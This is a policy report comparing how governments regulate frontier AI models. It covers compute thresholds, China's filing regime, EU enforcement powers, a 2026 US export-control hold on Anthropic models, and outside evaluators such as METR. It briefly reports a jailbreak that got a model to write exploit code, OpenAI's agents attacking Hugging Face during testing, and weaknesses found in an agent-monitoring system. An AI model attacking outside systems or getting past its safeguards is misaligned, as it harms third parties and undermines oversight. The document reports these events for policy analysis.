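Japan, Singapore, the United Kingdom and India have no comparable statutory duties for frontier developers. Japan relies on guidance and the threat of publicity. Prabhakar and colleagues explain that Singapore uses voluntary guidance for industry. In January 2026, Singapore issued a framework for AI agents. The United Kingdom leaves AI to existing sector regulators. India has a data protection law and is still developing its structure for AI governance.

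### Why compute thresholds differ

The American and Korean threshold of 10^26 operations comes from President Biden's 2023 executive order. EU negotiators, who were drafting their own rules at about the same time, used the order as a benchmark but chose 10^25 for the strictest duties. They also set a lower tier at 10^23, where developers need only technical documentation and a copyright policy.

The threshold reflects how many companies legislators want to regulate. A stated aim of SB 53 is to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, and its heaviest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The EU wanted to cover a broader set of harms, including manipulation and violations of rights. The lower threshold covers many more models. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that three models (Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5) exceeded 10^26 operations and that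 about 15 more exceeded 10^25. The true numbers are probably higher, since developers often keep their training computation secret.

A threshold of this kind can miss a small but dangerous model. Governor Newsom raised this problem when he vetoed SB 1047, warning that a law aimed at the most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security. DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, made legislators worry about distillation, in which a developer trains a cheap model on the outputs of a more capable one. New York added a tier for distilled models that cost at least $5 million, then dropped it. CSIS suggests that legislators saw the flaw in naming one technique when another might soon replace it.

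The revenue test leaves another gap. California requires a start-up that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations to report incidents and publish a basic description, but not to have a safety framework. Only large developers face the law's civil penalties, so the state has little means of enforcing even the start-up's limited duties.

The EU's AI Office can designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk. California considered a weaker version of this power but abandoned it. Instead, a state department will recommend changes to the definitions every year from 2027. In South Korea, one of nine bills introduced between late June and early August 2026 to amend the AI Basic Act would let the government designate high-risk models (안, 2026, *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*).

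South Korea's current rule can also exempt a large model. According to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea*, the rule covers only systems that pass the compute threshold, use cutting-edge technology and pose a significant risk to safety and fundamental rights. ITIF, a think tank that favours light regulation, still calls the threshold blunt in *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025) and would prefer rules based on how systems perform. China's registration rule depends on whether a service can influence the public, so it avoids the problem of counting computation. But that test does little to identify models that could help with a cyberattack.

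### One model under several laws

Suppose an American company with annual revenue of $10 billion trains a model with 3×10^26 operations and offers it as a chatbot around the world. Its training compute is 30 times the EU's threshold and three times the American and Korean thresholds.

| Jurisdiction | Main duties | Binding in December 2026? | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents, secure it; documentation and a copyright policy | Yes; the code is an optional way to comply | 3% of worldwide turnover, here $300 million |
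| California | Safety framework, release report, incident reports, internal-risk summaries, staff protection | Yes | $1 million per violation |
| New York | Almost the same, with faster incident reports and a disclosure statement, but no staff protection | From 1 January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| South Korea | Risk management, incident response, results sent to the ministry, a local representative | Yes, if the model also meets the technology and risk tests | 30 million won, about $21,000 |
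| China | Registration and a security assessment before a public launch; tests under GB/T 45654 | Registration and assessment yes; the standard is recommended | Depends on the law breached; officials can suspend the service |
| Japan, Singapore, UK, India | Follow guidance | No | None specific to frontier models; Japan can name the company |

The EU figure comes from Article 101 of the AI Act, which allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that New York's penalties were ten times larger until the 2026 amendment. The Korean limit comes from Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea's New AI Framework Act*.

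For this company, the maximum EU fine equals about 11 days of revenue. California's penalty for one violation equals less than an hour of revenue, and South Korea's fine equals about a minute. South Korea is not yet collecting its fine. Asia News Network's *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* reported a grace period of at least a year, during which the government would neither investigate companies nor impose sanctions.

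According to Eichen's *A window into South Korea's AI Basic Act*, South Korea requires a foreign company without a Korean address to appoint a representative if its total revenue exceeds 1 trillion won, its AI revenue exceeds 10 billion won, or it has a million daily users in the country.

If the company had used a tenth of the computation, 3×10^25 operations, the frontier rules in California, New York and South Korea would not have applied to the model, but the company's duties in the EU would have been the same.

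### How companies kept their Seoul promises

Companies had promised similar things long before most of these laws took effect. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 20 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They included OpenAI, Google, Meta and three Chinese developers, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI. The signatories agreed to assess risks throughout a model's life, set thresholds for intolerable risk, and publish a safety framework. They also agreed not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

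Eight of the 20 signatories, including all three Chinese ones, had not published a framework by December 2025, according to research cited by Zhang and colleagues. The published frameworks varied in quality. A tracker of the Seoul commitments cited by CSIS gave Anthropic a B-minus and the other leading developers a C or worse. The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, found in 2025 that only three of seven companies reported substantial tests for capabilities linked to large-scale dangers such as bioterrorism. SaferAI, which rates companies' risk management, gave the highest-scoring company 34%.

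Developers have found the promise to stop the hardest to keep. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate, arguing that it could not solve a collective problem alone. Yet two months later it gave only vetted organisations access to its Mythos model because the model was skilled at finding software vulnerabilities. CSIS considers this restriction consistent with the Seoul commitments, but notes that no authority could have forced it and that another company might have chosen differently.

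### How Chinese developers' frameworks compare

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and DeepSeek, signed safety commitments under a state-backed industry alliance. They pledged to assess models before release, test them with simulated attacks and fix the weaknesses they found. An updated version in July 2025 also covered the misuse of AI in "frontier fields", and five more companies signed it.

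The Chinese pledges describe work similar to that in Western frameworks, but they do not make safeguards conditional on a model's capabilities. OpenAI's framework, for example, sets thresholds for biological and chemical capabilities, cyber skills and AI self-improvement, and ties safeguards to each. The Chinese pledges also set no point at which a developer must stop.

The closest Chinese equivalent is a July 2025 framework from Concordia AI and the nonprofit Shanghai AI Laboratory. It has "yellow lines", which call for stronger protection and extra oversight, and "red lines", which can lead to limits on further development or release. One red line is making harmful biological agents easier to obtain and spread. The two organisations wrote the framework as a model for other developers, and it does not bind the companies that build China's most widely used systems.

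Chinese developers also disclose less. Concordia AI found that only three of 13 had published the results of risk evaluations. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and offensive cyber skills without releasing the findings. Undisclosed tests may still be sound, but outsiders cannot check them, and a developer can ignore a bad result without consequence.

### Similar texts, unequal enforcement

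Sceptics can argue that agreement on paper means little if governments enforce it so unevenly. *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies* (Faveri and Bhasin, 2026), which coded 74 national AI strategies by their goals, methods and principles, gives them some support. Support for research appeared in 71 strategies and ethical AI in 68, but the strategies split over human rights and public participation, which would give the ethical language some substance. Strategies impose no duties on developers, so this is only indirect evidence. The contrast between a $300 million fine and a $21,000 one is more direct evidence of uneven enforcement.

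Regulated companies may also prefer this approach. 심 (2026), in *AWS "한국 AI 기본법, 글로벌 규제의 참고 사례"*, reported that Amazon's cloud division presented the first year of South Korea's AI Basic Act, which emphasized guidance over punishment, as a reference for other countries. In the United States, the bills that became law were the ones closest to what companies already did. According to SB 53, the major developers had already adopted safety frameworks voluntarily. As bills advanced, legislators removed full shutdown powers and, in California and New York, compulsory outside evaluation. CSIS accepts that the measures with the widest support are the minimum that everyone involved could agree to.

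The best reply is that the Brussels Effect can make up for weak enforcement elsewhere, since a developer that tests a model properly for the EU has already done most of the work needed to comply in California and South Korea. Putting a familiar practice into law also lets states penalize companies that abandon it. Eight companies could break their Seoul promise without penalty, but a large developer that publishes no framework in California can now be taken to court.

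This reply is fairly convincing for American companies with European customers. It is much weaker for developers that sell mainly in their own country, as many Chinese developers do. It also depends on the EU using sanction powers that are only four months old.

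## What powers do governments take to test, delay or stop a model?

Most laws on frontier AI let developers decide whether to release a model. Governments differ in what they can do when they object to that decision. The table lists these powers roughly from mildest to most severe.

| Jurisdiction | Before release | After release |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Developers may submit a model for testing | No power specific to frontier models |
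| Japan | Officials issue guidance | Officials can name a company that ignores it |
| California | The developer publishes a report | The attorney general can seek civil penalties |
| South Korea | The developer assesses its own model | The science ministry can order a company to stop or correct a violation |
| United States (federal) | Developers may offer the government up to 30 days of early access | No power specific to AI, but the government used export controls in June 2026 |
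| EU | The developer notifies the European Commission but needs no permission | The Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model |
| China | A public service may not open until officials accept its filing | Officials can suspend the service |

These formal powers do little to explain what happened in 2026. The United States has no federal statute on frontier models, yet its government forced one of the world's most capable models off the market.

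### How China's filing procedure works

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services took effect on 15 August 2023. They cover companies that offer generative AI to the public in mainland China, and require a security assessment and a filing if the service could sway public opinion or mobilise people. In practice, this includes nearly every public chatbot. The company that offers the service must file, whether or not it trained the model. If it only connects its product to a model that has already been through the procedure, it can instead complete a lighter registration with provincial officials.

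A full filing has four steps:

1. The company tests its service, or hires a testing firm to do so, against the national standard GB/T 45654. Staff check at least 4,000 randomly chosen items of training data by hand, and at least 96% must be acceptable. They also write a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of the model's sampled answers must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it ought to refuse, but no more than 5% of those it ought to answer.
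2. The company sends its results to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. It encloses its user agreement, its rules for the people who label training data, its list of blocked keywords and its test questions.
3. Provincial officials check the documents and put questions to the model themselves. They can send the company away to make changes.
4. The regulator's national office in Beijing makes the final decision and issues a filing number. The company can then open the service.

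The regulator counted 302 completed filings by the end of 2024, 238 of them from that year.

In China, a company must complete a filing before it can launch an AI service to the public. The filing is nominally a notification, and Chinese law uses a different word for a licence. But the Interim Measures set no deadline for the decision, so officials can hold a service back by not finishing their review. The James Madison Institute, an American free-market think tank, calls this veto power over the AI products that Chinese citizens can use, which is a fair description of the procedure for services offered to the public.

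Most of the testing concerns content. Of the standard's 31 headings, eight cover breaches of "core socialist values", such as inciting subversion or damaging the country's image. Nine cover discrimination, five cover commercial misconduct, and seven cover the rights of other people, including privacy. The last two cover inaccurate or unreliable answers in sensitive services such as medical advice. No heading covers how much a model could help someone carry out a cyberattack, or whether it could escape human control.

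The procedure applies only to public services, so a company can train a powerful model and use it internally without filing anything. It also appears to let a developer publish a model's weights without a filing, as long as the developer offers no public service in mainland China. China's veto therefore gives it much more control over what its public can ask a chatbot than over the dangerous capabilities of the open-weight models its companies release abroad.

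### What the EU's AI Office can do

The EU does not require permission before release. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks once a model reaches 10^25 operations, or once the developer knows that it will, but need not wait for a reply. The EU's power comes afterwards, through the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. Since 2 August 2026 the office has been able to use three articles of the AI Act:

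- Article 91 lets it demand documents and information from the developer.
- Article 92 lets it evaluate the model, or appoint independent experts to do so, if the documents are not enough to judge compliance or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk. It can ask for access through an interface or to the source code.
- Article 93 lets it require a developer to comply, to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

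The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover for breaching the safety duties, supplying misleading information, refusing access for an evaluation or ignoring an order under Article 93. It must first share its preliminary findings and hear the company's reply. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine. Developers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 into compliance.

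The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the EU finalised in the summer of 2026, delayed many of the EU's rules on uses of AI but kept its rules on models. It postponed the duties for high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants, by 16 months, from August 2026 to December 2027. The duties of general-purpose model developers had already applied for a year, and the Commission's power to enforce them began on schedule. Tanner and colleagues note that the AI Act's transparency rules also took effect on 2 August 2026.

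### What Executive Order 14409 set up

The Trump administration spent its first year trying to remove AI rules. It began to reconsider in April 2026, when Anthropic restricted access to its Mythos model, which could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities by itself. According to CSIS, the White House briefly explored having the government review the most capable models before their release. Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, talked of releasing such models only "after they've been proven safe".

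Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June, was much milder. The order gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary process, which works like this:

1. Officials develop classified tests of what AI models can do in cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) sets the threshold for a "covered frontier model" after consulting other officials, including the national cyber director and the president's science adviser.
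2. A developer can ask whether a model still in development is covered.
3. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, with the aim of protecting critical infrastructure.

The 30 days run until the partners get the model. The order sets no date for public release, so the public could wait much longer than a month.

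The Treasury, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA lead the work. The Commerce Department's standards institute, NIST, is only consulted, although its testing centre, CAISI, already had agreements to examine models from five developers. Tanner and colleagues point out that the order never directly mentions testing and leaves unclear whether early access will feed into CAISI's work or run alongside it.

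The order's refusal of licensing applies only to what the section on frontier models authorises. A later section expressly preserves the powers that agencies have under other laws, and the refusal gives companies no rights that they could enforce in court. Just Security argued that the president could not have created a licensing system anyway without using an existing statute or getting a new one from Congress. Ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department used an export statute.

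### How the US government held back Fable 5

Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, on 9 June. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against misuse, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners working on cyber defence. The US government helped test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before the launch, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026).

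Researchers at Amazon then found a way around some of those safeguards. They got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. In *Scoop* (2026), a report of 12 June by the news site Axios, an official said the administration had asked Anthropic to pause the release, without success.

At 5:21 that evening, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. The letter barred the company from giving any foreign national, anywhere in the world, access to either model without a licence, and threatened civil and criminal penalties. Lutnick did not explain why the restrictions were needed, according to Bloomberg's account of the letter in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The ban covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check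 its users' nationality, so it shut both models down for everyone.

The government and Anthropic disagreed about how serious the flaw was. David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, said the workaround made a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had put its consumer product ahead of safety. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reported that Amazon and five other companies had found a route to the full cyber abilities of the more advanced model. Anthropic disputed this in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). It reran the exploit demonstration on eight other models, including its own much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5, and all eight could produce the exploit. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but it named the models, which makes its claim easier to check than the government's. It also said officials had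 initially given it only verbal evidence.

The government ended the hold in two stages. On 26 June Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had made "significant progress" and could restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations without a licence, as Axios reported in *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and public access to Fable 5 resumed the next day.

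By then, Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers. It blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases, but also blocked more coding requests that were harmless. The company also went considerably further in its voluntary cooperation than it had before the hold, promising government evaluators earlier access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, and offering staff and computing power to help with the tests.

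### Whether the hold was lawful

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which tells a single company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. These letters take effect immediately and need no public consultation. The government had used them to block sales of advanced chips to China, but never to control access to an AI model.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is section 744.22(b) of the export regulations, which concerns items that could help foreign military intelligence.

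Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that section 744.22 is aimed at military-intelligence users from certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela, while the letter covered foreign nationals from every country. The essay also doubts that using a model counts as an export, because a user sends a prompt and gets an answer but never receives the model's weights or source code. The Commerce Department has long treated cloud computing as a service outside its export rules, and has said that potential access to a technology is not a release. Nor does it treat the release of a finished program to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, even though an engineer could, with a lot of work, reconstruct the source code from it. That weakens an argument the department could make, that foreign laboratories can copy a model's abilities by training on its answers.

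In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), the law professor Alan Rozenshtein is more sympathetic to the government. He considers the authority plausible because some of a model's answers, such as information needed to build cyberattack software, might themselves be controlled technology. That would justify a ban on all foreign access only if Anthropic's filters could not stop those answers, which the two sides disputed. Rozenshtein also mentions a bill that the House of Representatives passed in January 2026 to extend export controls to remote access. The House would have had less reason to pass it if the law already covered such access.

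Members of the House also questioned the procedure, asking in a letter of 18 June whether the department had carried out the interagency consultation and public notice that the 2018 act requires for emerging technologies (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that other agencies had conducted no review and that none was necessary (S&P Global, 2026).

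The courts never settled this. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued the government on 23 June but dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. A future administration could send a similar letter, and it is unclear whether a judge would uphold it.

### Did a voluntary system work as a veto?

On 25 June, Axios reported in *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) that the White House wanted OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to a small group of approved partners. It was the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI agreed, and the next day it opened a preview to about 20 government-approved companies, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI said this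 was not its preferred way to release models.

CAISI carried out further tests, and OpenAI sent engineers to Washington to answer questions. A source then told Axios that the administration had given the company the "green light" for a general release, which followed on 9 July, 13 days after the preview. In the same report, *Scoop* (2026), a White House official rejected that description, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release their models. The official added that the June order bars mandatory licensing, but the relevant section states only that it does not itself authorise such licensing.

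A week earlier, Lutnick had described the government's role differently, writing that the Commerce Department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026).

Think tanks on the left and right concluded that the United States now had licensing in all but name. The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called the arrangement a de facto involuntary system of approval. The left-leaning Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argued that the steps together created a licensing system, though no single step did. In its view, OpenAI agreed so readily because it had just seen what happened to Anthropic.

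Another possible explanation for the Fable 5 hold is the Pentagon's feud with Anthropic. The Pentagon had been fighting the company since February over its contract terms and had tried to label it a "supply chain risk". The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, celebrated the export controls, and the government reportedly had no plans to use them on comparable models. If the hold was mainly part of that feud, it is weak evidence of how the government would treat other developers. But OpenAI, which was on good enough terms with the Pentagon to have signed its own contract, still had to delay its launch.

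In June and July, the system worked as a temporary veto over two companies because refusing a request had become dangerous. Developers did not generally need approval. Anthropic released Fable 5 without permission and lost access to the market only afterwards, and the government pushed to end both restrictions quickly. This evidence also comes from a period when the voluntary process was still unfinished.

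On 4 August, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others agreed to the finished framework at the White House. The administration decided not to publish it, including its thresholds and list of covered models, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026). The framework was to exempt lower-cost open models, according to *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026). It was still secret in mid-October, when Conner asked in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) which models it covers and whether it stops developers from sharing them with other governments. A developer outside the agreement can't tell what it would have to do to avoid a letter like the one Anthropic received.

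### The bills before Congress

Members of Congress have responded by proposing a statutory power. *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, compared the three main bills, none of which had become law by 4 December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models, allow the government to block dangerous ones, and leave stronger state laws in force.

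- Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards, so the regulator could block a dangerous model without first having rules on how to build a safe one.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act is the only one of the three built around prior approval. A developer could not release an advanced model until the government agreed.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican supporter, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. It would also make developers liable if their models took unintended actions that harmed others, and would let the government limit how quickly capabilities grow. Most of its measures would not start for 18 months.

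The AI Kill Switch Act, a bipartisan federal bill, would go further than US state laws by requiring companies to build a way to shut down their systems. CSIS found that US state legislators have dropped this idea from their own frontier AI bills.

### For and against prior approval

One argument for prior approval is that some harms can't be reversed, such as those from releasing a dangerous open-weight model. Even if a model stays on a company's servers, an attacker could do a lot of damage before officials find and act on a flaw. Fable 5, for example, was available for three days. Another argument is that developers have reason to launch too early, because they bear the full commercial cost of a delay but only part of the harm from a bad release.

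Some developers accept part of this argument. OpenAI supported licensing in 2023. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in an essay shortly before the Fable 5 hold that the government should be able to block a model if outside assessors find unacceptable risks. Anthropic repeated this when it protested the hold, but wanted the power to come from a transparent process set out in law and based on technical facts.

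The main argument against approval powers is that a government can use them to pressure companies for other purposes. The James Madison Institute warns that officials could begin by asking for reasonable safety measures and later demand political changes to what a model is allowed to say. The Center for American Progress worries about favouritism. An administration could, for example, give its own party early access to a powerful model before an election and deny it to the opposition. A secret framework makes both kinds of abuse harder to detect.

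Officials may also be unable to tell which models are unsafe. The industry has no agreed way to measure the severity of jailbreaks, which are ways around a model's safeguards. Anthropic believes that perfect resistance to jailbreaks is currently impossible, so a government that refused approval over every narrow jailbreak would stop all releases. Anthropic and partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google have proposed scoring a jailbreak by how much capability it adds, how many kinds of attack it helps, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. Regulators would need something like this to make consistent decisions. Delay also harms security, because people who defend computer systems lose a tool for finding flaws before attackers do.

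Approval at release, including under a procedure like China's, would have come too late to stop OpenAI's agents from attacking Hugging Face during testing. The SAFE AI Act's evaluators inside companies might have noticed the problem.

The events of June strengthen the case for a statute more than the case for requiring prior approval every time. Several critics of the hold want the government to keep some power to stop a model. The Center for American Progress would allow temporary restrictions, with mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, wants a standard review process and proportionate remedies. The EU's system already has much of this, with graduated powers, a right to be heard and a court that can overturn fines. Its weakness is that an order to withdraw cannot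 recall open-weight models. Prior approval makes most sense for highly capable open-weight models, yet the American framework was reportedly going to exempt the cheaper ones.

### What governments exempt for themselves

Governments rarely apply these rules to their own armed forces and intelligence services. The EU's AI Act does not cover AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. South Korea's AI Basic Act has a similar exemption. The Council of Europe's treaty excludes national defence and lets its members exempt activities that protect their national security. China's Interim Measures apply only to services offered to the public, so they need no exemption for models that the army or a ministry uses internally.

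The United States has also objected when developers set their own limits. On 5 June, three days after the order on frontier models, President Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security. According to Tanner and colleagues, it directs agencies to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly restrict how the government uses their products. A developer can therefore lose government business for applying its own safety policy to a military customer.

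These exemptions create a conflict of interest when security agencies also oversee civilian models. The NSA decides which models Executive Order 14409 covers, but it also spies on foreign computer networks, and a model that finds unknown vulnerabilities is useful for spying. During the Fable 5 hold, an official told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own national security systems. Early access can help a government repair its defences before criminals or rival states get the same capability. It also lets intelligence agencies use the model before others can, and neither the order nor any published rule limits them to defensive use.

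## Which outside bodies do states allow to check developers?

Most states let developers decide whether an outsider examines their models and who that outsider is. Public testing institutes outside the EU also depend on developers' consent. No international body inspects developers.

### When an outside check is compulsory

| Rule | Must an outsider check the model? | Who picks the outsider? |
|---|---|---|
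| EU AI Act, routine evaluation | No, the developer can use its own staff | The developer |
| EU AI Act, Article 92 | Only if the AI Office decides to bring in independent experts | The AI Office |
| California's SB 53 | No, but a large developer must disclose how far outsiders took part | The developer |
| China's filing procedure | No, the company can test its own service or hire a testing firm | The company |
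| White House accord | Yes, but the accord is voluntary | The developer |

Legislators in California and New York dropped plans to require outside evaluation, and the federal government has relied on a voluntary commitment. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and technology executives signed an accord under which companies will work with "independent auditors", who will assess whether AI systems function as their designers intended (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026).

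The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the White House published a timetable for the six signatories: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Each is to hire an external auditor by 31 December. By the end of January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for its safety controls and should aim to convene an independent board committee to review compliance. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish, as Stan points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026), so a company can meet the December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor.

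The accord also leaves open who may audit developers, what independence requires and how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, describes a firm that helps design a developer's safety controls, agrees to a narrow audit of them and then reports favourably. Customers could mistake that report for an endorsement of the whole system. Desai runs a company that sells AI audits and would probably gain from stricter rules on who may do them, but auditors of company accounts have worked under such rules for decades because of similar conflicts of interest.

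Auditing a developer also takes the skills of both accountants, who know how to examine a company's controls and records, and technical evaluators, who understand how models behave and how people attack them. The AICPA, the American accountants' body, has started to combine these skills in a joint service with AIUC, which certifies AI agents and retests them every quarter.

Anthropic has set its own criteria for evaluators and decides who meets them. According to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), an evaluator needs expertise in testing frontier models and should neither own shares in the company nor depend on it financially or operationally. Anthropic works with SecureBio, Accenture and METR, a non-profit whose staff now have access similar to an employee's. It is also in early talks with Hugging Face, the platform that OpenAI's agents attacked.

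### What METR learned at Anthropic

METR's work at Anthropic in the autumn of 2026 is the best available example of what an outsider can learn when a developer cooperates. METR examined how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. If each model helps build the next one, capabilities could rise faster than any overseer can respond.

METR's team spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from 12 August to 29 October, with the equivalent of about 2.5 full-time employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The team held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training computation, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyse data.

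In its main measurement, METR found that Anthropic's scores on a composite of many benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Under other assumptions, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. After weighing this with other evidence, most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, but said that 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not surprise them. They guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.

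The access gave METR facts that nobody could learn from product launches, such as the date each model became available to most Anthropic employees, including models the company never released. METR also read the private version of a risk report that Anthropic had published in August. The public version described the speed-up as "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and called it "plausible" that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators.

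That difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets an early warning threshold for this kind of acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's models as of mid-July were low, but judged it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

### What Anthropic withheld

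Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's findings. It removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). In return, METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and say whether a conclusion depended on them. It therefore published a table of what it had seen but could not describe, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of the company's forecasts. Readers can see what kinds of evidence are missing, but they have to rely on METR's account of it.

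Anthropic justified the redactions by saying that the information could help other developers move faster. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for the company's safety policy, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, and added that the details were commercially sensitive. Outsiders can't easily tell the two reasons apart, since whatever would speed up a competitor is also worth money to Anthropic.

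The company also controlled the scope of the work. It could decline individual requests, and midway through the work it dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities research. Bot Mutiny reports that METR had not yet reached a conclusion on the subject.

Secrecy had mattered much less earlier in the year. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave the evaluators access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning. With a few exceptions noted in the text, nothing the companies removed was important to the conclusions. Secrecy probably mattered less because that exercise examined whether AI agents might act against the companies using them, while the November assessment concerned how fast one company was advancing, which its competitors would like to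 know.

### How far METR can restrain a developer

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors regulators place inside banks. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) rejects the comparison, arguing that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has, and that METR has too few staff and too many personal ties to the industry. METR itself says that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant with comparable ties to a client might have to withdraw from the audit.

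METR's record partly answers the charge about independence. In May, METR (2026) publicly concluded that an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the report relied on a small and badly framed staff survey. In the November assessment, METR disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and it had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work. During three weeks inside OpenAI, METR and another research group, Redwood Research, also found weaknesses in the system that monitors the company's AI agents. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected its working systems, though METR has not confirmed this.

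Gyges makes a stronger case about authority. A bank cannot dismiss its supervisor for writing a critical report, but METR acknowledges that it could lose access in future if it criticises redactions. An evaluator in that position can embarrass a developer but can't order it to do anything.

A more basic problem, according to Cotra (2026) in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, is that nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control. A model that scores well on alignment tests may only have learned to pass them. Redactions therefore do more harm here than in accounting. People trust a financial auditor without seeing the invoices because the auditor applies rules everyone knows. No such rules exist for loss of control, so other researchers need the evidence to develop them.

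### Public testing institutes

Government testers can hold security clearances, which makes developers' secrets easier to handle. Scholefield and colleagues describe a proposal to divide testing on this basis. Private auditors would run large numbers of standard tests through the same interface that ordinary users have. Public auditors would run the tests that concern critical risks and require access to a model's weights or internal workings.

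Britain's AI Security Institute and America's CAISI already do some checks on developers, but only with the developers' agreement. The American body signed its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024 and now has agreements with five developers. The EU's AI Office can require developers to give it access, but it has had that power only since August 2026, whereas the British and American bodies have already examined many models before release.

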